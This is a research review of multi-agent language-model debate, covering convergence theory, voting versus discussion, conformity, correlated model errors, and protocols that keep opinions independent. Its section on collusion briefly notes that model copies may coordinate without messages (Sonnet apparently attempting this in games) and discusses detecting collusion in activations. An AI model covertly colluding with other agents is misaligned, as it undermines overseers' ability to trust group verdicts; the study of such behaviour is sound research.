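Agents can converge while the average quality of their answers stays the same. Choi, Zhu and Li prove this for an idealised simultaneous debate in *Debate or Vote* (2025). In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After every round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer, including itself.

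Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each answers correctly with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five will be right. An agent that reads three right answers and two wrong ones updates its weights to 6 and 4, so its belief in the right answer is still 0.6. If all five answers are right, its belief rises to 0.8, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 0.3. Averaged over all possible outcomes, its belief remains 0.6.

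In general, let $S$ be an agent's total weight, $p$ its belief in the right answer and $n$ the number of answers it reads. If those answers are on average right with the same probability $p$, the expected new belief is

$$\frac{Sp + np}{S+n} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. The agents' beliefs can move a long way in a particular debate, and they move together because all the agents read the same answers. But on average they move neither towards the truth nor away from it.

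A majority vote, by contrast, is more accurate than the individual agents. If five agents answer without seeing each other's answers, and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. Under the same assumptions, this falls to 66.7% if they vote after one exchange, because their errors are no longer independent. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for essentially all of the gain from multi-agent debate.

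Their experiments mostly support this. Five agents answered questions from seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical exams and common-sense reasoning. The table gives average accuracy for the best of the nine combinations of debate layout and length they tried.

| | Single agent | Best debate | Blind majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

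On Qwen, the vote's entire lead comes from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. On Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. The results are therefore stronger evidence that debate adds little to a vote than that voting is superior.

The individual agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. But groups of Qwen agents scored only 67% on arithmetic after three rounds of one form of debate, compared with 81% for a single agent. A drop that large is hard to explain if debate leaves beliefs unchanged on average.

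### What the theory leaves out

In the theory, agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If correct reasoning were more convincing than incorrect reasoning, beliefs would drift towards the truth. Choi and colleagues showed how much this could help by using the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, up from 70.8% for an ordinary debate. They then tried versions that don't need the answer key. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, and in another, they copied the majority 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate but stayed below the blind vote on average.

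The proof also requires that the answers an agent reads are as likely to be right as its own. A weak agent among strong ones should improve by reading their answers, which may be part of what happened in Xu's mixed teams. Choi and colleagues extend the theory to unequal agents by showing that a measure of the group's belief stays constant instead. When they gave agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate beat the vote on medical questions by at most 1.8 points, or five questions.

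Stronger agents can also have more influence when no answer is correct. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed three models from one family in populations of 24 agents. Each model's agents started with a memory full of one meaningless label, such as "fmhja" for Claude Opus. A randomly chosen speaker then said a label and a randomly chosen listener remembered it, repeatedly, until the population agreed. In all seven families, populations agreed on the strongest model's label most often. The researchers suggest that stronger models have more influence because they repeat the most common label in their memory more consistently. These agents spoke in pairs instead of simultaneous rounds, but the result suggests that any mixed group may adopt its strongest member's answer for reasons unrelated to the answer's quality.

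The most important omission is that agents sometimes have different evidence. Unlike a vote, a discussion can combine facts that no single agent has seen together.

### When agents keep dissent to themselves

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*. Five agents on a hiring panel choose between two candidates, and the better candidate is the one with more positive findings. All the agents read a briefing that contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. In the hardest version, each agent also has three private notes, one for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger. Each agent therefore counts four to three for the weaker candidate, so all five choose wrongly in a blind vote. If they pool their notes, the count is eleven to eight for the stronger candidate. In other versions,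 up to three agents have enough private notes to choose correctly on their own.

Each agent first gives a blind answer, and then the agents hold three rounds of simultaneous discussion. In each round, an agent makes a public recommendation and can disclose one of its notes. In a separate call, it gives a private answer that no other agent will see.

Mansuri and colleagues use these records to estimate how often agents go along with a majority they disagree with. They examine each case in which an agent's private answer in one round differs from the majority recommendation it sees in the next. The withholding rate, $c$, is the share of these cases in which the agent then publicly recommends the majority's choice. The internalisation rate, $a$, is how often its new private answer also changes to match. The net correction rate, $\gamma$, measures how much more often agents that face disagreement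 switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

Now suppose that almost everyone is wrong and only a small minority is right. An agent in the minority goes along with the majority with probability $c$ and then adopts its answer with probability $a$, so the minority loses members at a rate of $ca$. With probability $1-c$ the agent speaks up, and the net effect of voiced dissent is to add members at a rate of $(1-c)\gamma$. The minority grows if

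$$(1-c)\gamma > ca, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, for example, the threshold $c^*$ is about 0.55. If agents withhold dissent 30% of the time, the minority gains 0.42 and loses 0.15, so it can win the others over. At 80%, the minority gains 0.12 and loses 0.40, so it disappears. The threshold exists only if each agent sees at least three others, because with a single partner, one correct statement is already the majority view.

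This explains why discussion stops being useful above the threshold. Discussion can beat a vote only on questions where the initial majority is wrong. If every agent in the correct minority abandons its answer on those questions, the discussion ends with the same answer as the vote.

The researchers estimated $c$ and $c^*$ for nine language models under three instructions, which told agents to be honest even if everyone else disagreed, gave no guidance, or asked them to value cohesion. Their Bayesian method lets the rates vary between tasks and gives a range of plausible values for each. As predicted, the gain from discussion shrank as the withholding rate rose relative to the threshold. The same pattern appeared on two other benchmarks but was unclear on a third, where agents that reconsidered were more likely to get worse than better. The theory also underestimates how often groups recover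 from a wrong majority, because they recover when agents share the decisive notes, which the equations do not include.

"Withholding" is a misleading name for some of what $c$ measures. When the majority honestly convinces an agent, the agent changes both its public and its private answer, and the method counts this as withholding followed by internalisation. A follow-up experiment suggests that the distinction matters. Making agents always go along with the majority nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. The gain increased when agents never went along, but only for GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had differed. The other three models tested already gave the same answers in private as in public, so they had little hidden disagreement to reveal.

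Reasoning models withheld less but internalised more, and they stayed above the threshold under all three instructions. When Mansuri and colleagues turned reasoning off, the models internalised less and gained more from discussion.

Reasoning models also tended to disclose notes that supported their own recommendation. In the hardest version of the hiring task, every agent initially prefers the weaker candidate and has one note for that candidate and two against. If each agent first discloses the note that supports its choice, the group sees five more notes favoring the weaker candidate. GPT-4o-mini disclosed enough evidence more often than the reasoning models did and gained more from discussion, although it made worse use of the disclosed evidence. The study doesn't establish why reasoning models share selectively. Asking for a recommendation and a single note in the same reply may encourage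 agents to argue for their choice, and the prompt contains no instruction to disclose evidence against their own view.

### Persuasion, conformity and instability

An agent that changes its answer may have found a peer's reasons convincing, followed the others' answers regardless of their reasons, or changed for reasons unrelated to its peers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these causes by varying what agents saw in the second round. Five copies of GPT-4o first answered 4,900 exam questions without seeing one another's answers, and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each copy then reconsidered those questions under three separate conditions: with no peer messages, with only its peers' answers, and with their answers and reasoning.

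| Earliest condition in which the agent changed its answer | Share of cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peer messages | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers only | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The second and third rows count a change only if the agent switched to an answer that a peer had given. In 32.4% of the 5,200 cases, the agent never changed its answer, and the remaining 2.8% fit none of these patterns.

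In the first condition, a reflection control, more than a third of the agents' answers changed. Of the agents that did not change on their own, 29.3% adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the answers, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. Strict conformity isn't necessarily a mistake, since a peer's answer is some evidence, and it corrected slightly more errors than it introduced. The changes that required reasoning introduced more errors than they corrected, though the difference of 20 is small enough to be chance.

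Some of what the table counts as strict conformity is probably instability too. On another set of questions, GPT-4o's two answers to an identical prompt differed 22.4% of the time, so an agent that kept its answer in one call without peers might have changed it in another. The rates also depend heavily on the model. Without any peer messages, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

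Discussion improved the accuracy of individual agents but not of the group. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 36.9% at first, 42.2% after reflection and 45.9% after reading peers' reasoning. On all the questions, a majority vote scored 77.35% after either reflection or discussion. Compared with reflection, discussion corrected 107 majority verdicts but made another 107 wrong, and it used 57% more text. An agent that joins a majority that is already right becomes more accurate but does not change the result of the vote.

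### Whether wrong peers have more influence than right ones

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) found that wrong answers spread more easily than right ones, which removes one reason to expect discussion to beat the martingale prediction. Four small open models answered 2,500 questions alone and then saw answers, without reasons, from six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimously correct peers had less effect, raising the share of errors that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

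Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that an answer without reasoning may be enough to create doubt but not to explain a solution. Their baseline also exaggerates the contrast because the correct answer already led in the divided group, where three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. Changing to six wrong peers reverses that lead, while changing to six correct peers only extends it. Gemma-2-9B hardly ever follows a unanimous group, but Qwen2.5-7B almost always does, whether the group is right or wrong. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers when its peers were unanimously wrong and 98.2% of its wrong answers when they were unanimously correct.

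A baseline without peers allows a fairer comparison of correct and wrong peers. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), an agent that saw no peers endorsed a false answer on 14.2% of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share fell to 9.0% when its peers were correct and rose to 32.6% when they were wrong. Wrong peers added more errors than correct peers removed, but there were also far more correct answers to spoil than errors to fix. Correct peers eliminated over a third of the errors, while wrong peers spoiled about a fifth of the other answers.

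An agent's accuracy depends heavily on how many of its peers are correct. In one of Hao's tests, agents were right 14.0% of the time when one of their four peers had the correct answer, 61.2% when two did, and 89.2% when three did. When the team adjusted for how many peers supported an agent's first answer, helpful changes were more common than harmful ones, provided that at least one peer was right. But among the agents that were initially wrong and stayed wrong on reflection, 49.2% had no correct peer, and only 11.3% faced a correct majority. GPT-4o was reasonably good at recognising a correct answer that had support, but such answers were often missing.

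### Narrower than human groups

Agents also converge on tasks with no fixed set of answers. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, ran 7,500 discussions in which agents summarised online comments in short thematic labels. Each agent wrote a first label separately, and then they took turns revising them. In groups of three and five, the labels came to vary along fewer dimensions of meaning, while groups of two changed little. As in the DeGroot example, most of the narrowing happened at the first exchange, when the agents first saw each other's labels.

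People also converge when they discuss a topic, but less than language-model agents do. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 697 groups of four Americans discussing topics such as euthanasia and astrology. Each person privately rated a statement on a six-point scale, talked to each of the other three in turn, and rated it again. Before each conversation, both partners posted a short public message stating their view. The researchers then gave language-model agents the participants' demographic details, initial opinions and first posts, and had them simulate the rest of the experiment.

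In a subset of 39 groups, the average distance between two members' public positions fell by 0.07 points among people and by 0.41 among agents running on Llama-3.1-8B. People's private positions ended up 0.02 points further apart, while the agents' moved 0.44 closer together. In the larger tests, agents' private positions also converged more than people's, but the difference in public convergence was less consistent. On one set of topics, the Llama agents' public positions converged no more than people's, although those of agents running on two other small models converged much more.

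Chuang and colleagues also fitted a version of the DeGroot model to the human data. In each round, the fitted model gave a person's own position a weight of about 86% and their partner's about 14%. It still predicted more than four times as much public convergence as occurred. Averaging can only bring two people closer together, while in a real conversation they sometimes move apart.

Like people, the agents moved towards their partners' positions, but more strongly. Training Llama on the human conversations brought its convergence much closer to the human level. With GPT-4o-mini, removing each agent's initial opinion and first post from its prompt roughly doubled convergence, so agents seem to stay closer to their first answers when they can still read them.

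## When agreement is not evidence: shared errors and false consensus

Several agents can arrive at the same wrong answer in three ways. They may make the same mistake before they communicate, because they run on the same model or on models with the same misconception. One agent may make a mistake that the others adopt during discussion. Or the agents may collude, in the strict sense of deliberately coordinating on an answer.

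When agents unanimously make a mistake and are said to "collude on errors", they usually share a misconception or have copied an answer, and neither requires intent.

### Errors that models share before any contact

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42.3% of their joint errors, against 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

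Some of this agreement has simple explanations. Models may choose the same wrong option because it is tempting, as it would be to people. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. Faulty keys could also help explain why more accurate models agree more.

Accurate models also agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for this with a measure of similarity beyond chance:

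$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions and both wrong on 9%. On a third of that 9%, they would pick the same wrong option by chance, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. If the models actually agree on 76% of the questions, $\kappa$ is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5.

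Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. The models are now old, and both studies rely on multiple-choice questions.

Language models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is loose because the human values come from earlier research. Some correlation is also expected, since any surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose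 the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### Why copies of one model are the weakest check

When one model answers a question repeatedly, part of its error varies between attempts and part stays the same. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. On each problem, a model's attempts scattered almost independently around the same wrong value. Averaging more attempts therefore makes the result more consistent but does not remove the shared error.

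Other models can correct that common error only if they don't make it too, but the 15 small models in the study mostly did. Their errors correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 with statistics less sensitive to extreme questions, and errors were not clearly more alike within a model family than across families.

In other studies, model family does make a difference. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, some of which differed only in their prompts, to check labels for products sold online. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1.

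| Average correlation between errors | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Mixing model families therefore helps, though sometimes very little. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found a large benefit on mathematics by comparing ways to choose among 12 solutions that one model, Qwen3-235B, wrote for each problem. On 30 problems from the AIME competition, the model's most common answer was right 11 times, and when Qwen scored its own solutions, it picked a right one 9 times. A panel of four models from different companies, each of which had solved the problem blind, picked the right answer 17 times, the most possible with those solutions.

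The other panel members may have been better at these problems, but Liu reports that mixed panels also won when the models were equally accurate. On graduate-level science questions, the panel's lead shrank to 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

Giving copies of one model different roles may not help much. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a small pilot in which a team improved when a stronger model checked a weaker one's plan, but gained nothing when one model filled all three roles.

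### How many independent opinions a group is worth

Averaging the errors of $n$ independent agents divides their variance by $n$. If the errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the variance falls only by a factor of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

This is the effective number of independent voters. It equals $n$ when $\rho$ is zero and 1 when all agents err together.

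Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18.$$

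Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent voters. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were also equivalent to about 2.6, and Chen's average correlations imply 2.0 to 2.4 for 15 models.

A majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). That is well below the 99.99% that Kohli calculates for independent models, but well above 72%, so blind agreement was still useful evidence. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed.

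The formula has an important limitation. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that it describes the averaging of errors, and a majority vote can behave very differently. Suppose A, B and C are each wrong half the time on four equally common types of question:

| Type of question | Who is wrong in group 1 | Who is wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
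| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, any two agents are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, the same rate as for independent agents. The correlation between their errors is therefore zero, and the formula gives three effective voters. But the majority is right 75% of the time in group 1 and only 25% in group 2.

Chen proves that, in general, pairwise correlations can't determine how often all models fail together, and recommends measuring this directly because voting can't recover an answer that no model gave. In a larger test of 67 models, every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations. Strict grading may explain some of these failures. Liu used the full set of 500 problems from which the 330 came, and Qwen3-235B alone solved all but seven of them in at least one of 12 attempts.

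Liu also found that all four panel members gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of the graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of a broader set of exam questions, but never on the AIME problems. The models had no contact, so hiding their answers from one another could not have prevented these mistakes.

### What discussion adds to shared errors

To measure how much discussion adds, Batra and colleagues compared how three copies of a small model did when they debated and when each reconsidered alone. The table covers questions with reference answers, except numeric ones.

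| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: debate compared with the blind vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (inconclusive) | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity: debate compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Effective voters after three rounds of reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| Effective voters after three rounds of debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

Agents unanimously gave a wrong answer more often in debate than under reflection. The rate was higher for both models, at 9.8% of questions versus 6.6% for Qwen and 19.2% versus 11.8% for Llama. After debate, Qwen's majority was wrong on 10.8% of the questions, so about nine in ten of its wrong majority answers were unanimous.

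Llama's overall gain was small because, compared with the blind vote, debate raised its accuracy on safety questions from 73.9% to 78.1% but lowered it on knowledge and reasoning from 75.7% to 71.6%. On knowledge and reasoning, wrong unanimity was 22.9% after debate, about twice the 11.0% under reflection.

These differences are small enough for technical problems to distort. Batra's team counted only questions on which the program could read every agent's answer. Including the other questions would have widened debate's lead over the vote to about three points, merely because unreadable answers were most common in the first round. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that debate had looked worse than the alternatives only because its transcripts grew too long for the models.

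Even without communication, three copies of one model amounted to only 1.3 to 1.6 effective voters, so most of the independence was missing before the agents discussed anything. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate removed nearly all the remaining independence, leaving 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection.

A group with an effective number of one can still be more accurate than a single agent. Take again three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time on questions with two options, and suppose they all adopt the majority's answer after reading one another's answers. Their effective number is now one, but they are still right 78.4% of the time. Before the discussion, a split vote was a useful warning, because the majority was right 70% of the time when the agents were split and 92.7% of the time when they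 were unanimous. After the discussion every verdict is unanimous, so nobody can tell from the final answers which verdicts began as split votes.

After twelve rounds of debate, 94 to 99% of the groups that initially disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36% under reflection. In the shorter debates, groups that began split two to one and became unanimous ended with the initial majority's answer 73 to 83% of the time. Copying one agent at random would produce 67%, so the majority's answer had a modest advantage.

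The pull towards wrong answers was about as strong as the pull towards right ones on Qwen and Gemma, and stronger on Llama. When the initial majority was wrong, debate on Qwen and Llama ended with all three agents giving that wrong answer 76% of the time. Under reflection, this happened 54% of the time on Qwen and 43% on Llama.

### What would count as collusion

In Batra's study, the agents already shared many errors when they worked alone, and reading one another added more. Collusion isn't needed to explain their unanimous mistakes, and nothing in the procedure rewarded them for agreeing on wrong answers.

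To demonstrate collusion, researchers would have to show that the agents could answer correctly alone but chose not to in the group. The shared error should also depend on each agent expecting the others to go along, and it should disappear when the agents can't coordinate or have nothing to gain. An explicit plan in their messages would strengthen the case, though written reasoning is an unreliable record of how a model reached its decision.

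Agents that answer differently in public and in private aren't necessarily colluding. In the hiring experiments by Mansuri's team, some agents publicly recommended a candidate they privately rejected, but each may have given in to the majority. Agents might collude even without exchanging messages. Copies of one model may predict each other well enough to coordinate, as Sonnet seemed to attempt in the three-player games.

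Researchers have also begun to look for collusion in models' internal activations. Any such detector needs a control, because it could be responding to the topic of the conversation instead of to collusion. Batra and colleagues found a similar problem with detectors for emotions and moral concepts. When they shuffled the training labels so that the detectors had nothing meaningful to learn, the detectors still partly separated moral questions from knowledge questions, because activations differ by topic. The median score on Qwen was 0.685, where 0.5 is chance.

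### When each agent holds different facts

Premature convergence does the most harm when the agents need to combine what they know. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the shared facts favour a wrong option and only the private facts, taken together, point to the right one. The hardest version of the hiring task has this structure.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose a safe place to go. West City lies across a bridge and has well-supplied hotels. East Town lies beyond a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has a driveway and walking trails, but a mudslide blocks the trails and the school there lacks privacy. All four agents know these facts, which make North Hill look like the worst choice.

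Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, while the driveway to North Hill remains open. Each fact means little alone, and the agents don't know that the others have different information. Because all the agents start from the same misleading facts, they would tend to make the same mistake even if they ran on unrelated models and answered without seeing each other's answers.

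Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. Before discussion, agents were right between 8% and 22% of the time, depending on the model. After discussion, average accuracy across models was 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents that received all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1%, while GPT-5-nano did not improve. On three of the tasks, groups of people improved from 12.5% to 38.5%, and groups of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8% to 23.3%. People given all the facts scored lower than GPT-4.1 given all the facts, so the human groups came closer than the GPT-4.1 groups to their full-information score.

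The agents failed mainly because they didn't mention what they knew. In a test on 18 tasks, the program made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round, and accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Longer discussion was no substitute. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20, though the margins of error are wide.

A short procedure helped GPT-4.1 agents almost as much as full disclosure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted, and accuracy reached 80.0%. Telling one of the four agents to argue against the others was less dependable. On a smaller set of tasks, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

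Most of the tasks came from an automatic generator, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. So the 30.1% should not be read as an estimate of how often groups succeed in ordinary work.

### How facts drop out over rounds

Even facts that agents mention may later disappear from the discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracks them with a method called DelibTrace. GPT-5 divides the background of a contested issue into short factual statements and marks those whose omission could change the judgement. Each agent receives some of the facts and an initial position, yes or no. After every round, another model checks which facts appear in the agents' messages.

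The method scores the group by comparing the set of facts the agents started with, $X$, with the set in their latest messages, $Y$:

$$J(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}.$$

If the agents start with ten critical facts and still mention six, the score is 0.6. The table gives the average score for critical facts in 1,044 discussions of news topics where every agent could read every other agent's messages.

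| | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The largest loss, about 72%, came when GPT-4.1 agents passed messages along a chain or through a tree. The losses were smaller on everyday moral conflicts from Reddit but followed the same pattern.

A fact that agents no longer mention may remain in an earlier message or have already shaped their opinions. But if the program passes on only the latest round, no agent can consult the fact again once all of them have left it out. The scores alone also don't show how much of the loss comes from reading other agents' messages and how much from restating an answer more briefly.

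Wan and colleagues also report scores for individual agents. These fall much further, partly because the formula penalises even harmless additions. An agent that keeps its own four facts and adds four from a peer scores only 0.5.

The agents' positions converged as the facts disappeared. They ended up much less divided than people in real online discussions, and their final positions remained close to the underlying model's existing bias. Their consensus may therefore reflect that bias more than the evidence they exchanged.

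### Judging the discussion separately from its answer

If agreement can come from copying or from lost facts, the course of the discussion has to be part of the evaluation. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose four measures that don't require a correct answer:

- Engagement: how much agents change their positions, with more weight for changes that come with good reasons.
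- Responsiveness: how often those changes bring an agent closer to the rest of the group.
- Influence asymmetry: whether the others move mainly towards one agent.
- Balance: whether the group converges gradually.

Balance is the most direct test for premature convergence. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\text{Balance} = \left(1 - \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{V}{T-2}\right),$$

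where $C_{\text{total}}$ is the total fall in the spread of opinions over $T$ rounds, $C_{\max}$ is the largest fall in a single round, and $V$ counts how often the spread switches between shrinking and growing. If the spread falls from 1.2 to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, balance is 0.67. If it drops to 0.3 at the first exchange and stays there, balance is zero, although both groups end equally close together.

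To check their four process measures, Pitre and colleagues told agents to misbehave in specific ways. Early convergence lowered balance by 76%, more than it lowered any other measure, and a domineering agent mainly affected the measure of influence. On 100 exam questions, whether a group reached consensus hardly predicted whether it was right, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.20. The average of the four measures predicted correctness much better, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.57.

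That advantage may be exaggerated. A judge model rates the agents' reasons, and if it recognises the correct answer, it may give higher ratings to the agents that reach it. On multiple-choice questions, the responsiveness measure also rewards an agent for switching to a more popular answer, even though a conforming agent would do the same. Researchers can use the measures to detect a sudden collapse or a dominant agent, but they need something like a reflection control or an experiment with altered messages to distinguish persuasion from copying.

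### How often discussion corrects a wrong majority

Discussion does sometimes correct a wrong majority. In the same experiment, Pitre and colleagues found that when most agents began with a wrong answer, the group recovered in 74% of the debates that scored well on process and 40% of those that scored poorly. Part of this gap comes from the scoring itself, because a group can't recover unless its agents change their answers, and engagement measures those changes.

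These recovery rates are unusually high. The agents had complementary roles, and some could look up outside evidence, so discussion could bring in information that the initial majority lacked.

Batra's agents had no such advantage, but they also overturned some wrong majorities. Among the groups that began split two to one and became unanimous on the right answer, the initial majority had been wrong in 24% of cases with Qwen, 36% with Llama and 18% with Gemma.

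Discussion can also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. *SLMJury* (2026) had three copies of Qwen3-4B judge whether solutions were correct. When they initially disagreed, wrong peers persuaded the correct agent to change its judgment in 35 to 40% of cases. Accuracy after debate was 87.0%, slightly below a single agent's 87.8%.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* makes the broadest comparison, covering 23 open models and five tasks. Discussion improved on a single answer, with agents changing wrong answers to right ones in 7.6% of cases and right answers to wrong ones in 4.0%. However, a vote among independent answers was at least as accurate as discussion for the same amount of generated text.

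## Protocols that keep opinions independent

If a vote among blind answers is hard to beat, anyone who still wants a discussion should at least collect those answers first.

### Blind drafts and restricted exchange

*Voting or Consensus?* tested two ways of keeping opinions independent in teams of three agents running on Llama 3 8B. In the default discussion the agents took turns, and the researchers noticed that later speakers often just improved the first agent's answer instead of proposing their own. In All-Agents Drafting, every agent writes a solution alone before the usual turn-taking begins. In Collective Improvement, the agents also start by writing solutions alone, but they never talk to each other. In each later round, every agent sees only the solutions from the previous round and writes a new one, so the protocol is simultaneous.

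The team also tested two prompts that changed the messages themselves. One instructed agents to criticise earlier answers, and the other let them share their reasoning but not their final solutions. The team tested all four versions on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

| Version | Similarity of final answers | Mean accuracy |
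|---|---|---|
| Default turn-taking | 0.888 | 58.3% |
| All-Agents Drafting | 0.870 | 62.8% |
| Collective Improvement | 0.845 | 65.7% |
| Critical prompt | 0.843 | 59.4% |
| Reasoning only | 0.916 | 51.9% |

The paper gives the average gain as 3.3 points for All-Agents Drafting and 7.4 for Collective Improvement, although its abstract presents both as maximums. (The accuracies in the table put the first gain at 4.5.)

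Variety alone doesn't explain the gains. The critical prompt made the final answers as dissimilar as Collective Improvement did, but it added only 1.1 points, a gain the researchers don't consider reliable. Hiding the final solutions made the answers more alike and lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. This may be because a peer's reasoning influences agents more than its answer alone does, as Batra and colleagues found in their experiments.

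Blind drafts need no extra calls, because every agent writes something in the first round anyway, and the program can run those calls in parallel. A drawback of Collective Improvement is that agents can't ask each other questions, which matters when each holds different facts. It also works only with a vote, so its average covers fewer decision rules than the average for All-Agents Drafting, and the two averages aren't strictly comparable. The most important missing baseline is a vote on the blind drafts without discussion, which might account for most of the gain. On the larger Llama 3 70B, discussion seldom beat a single agent that reasoned step by step.

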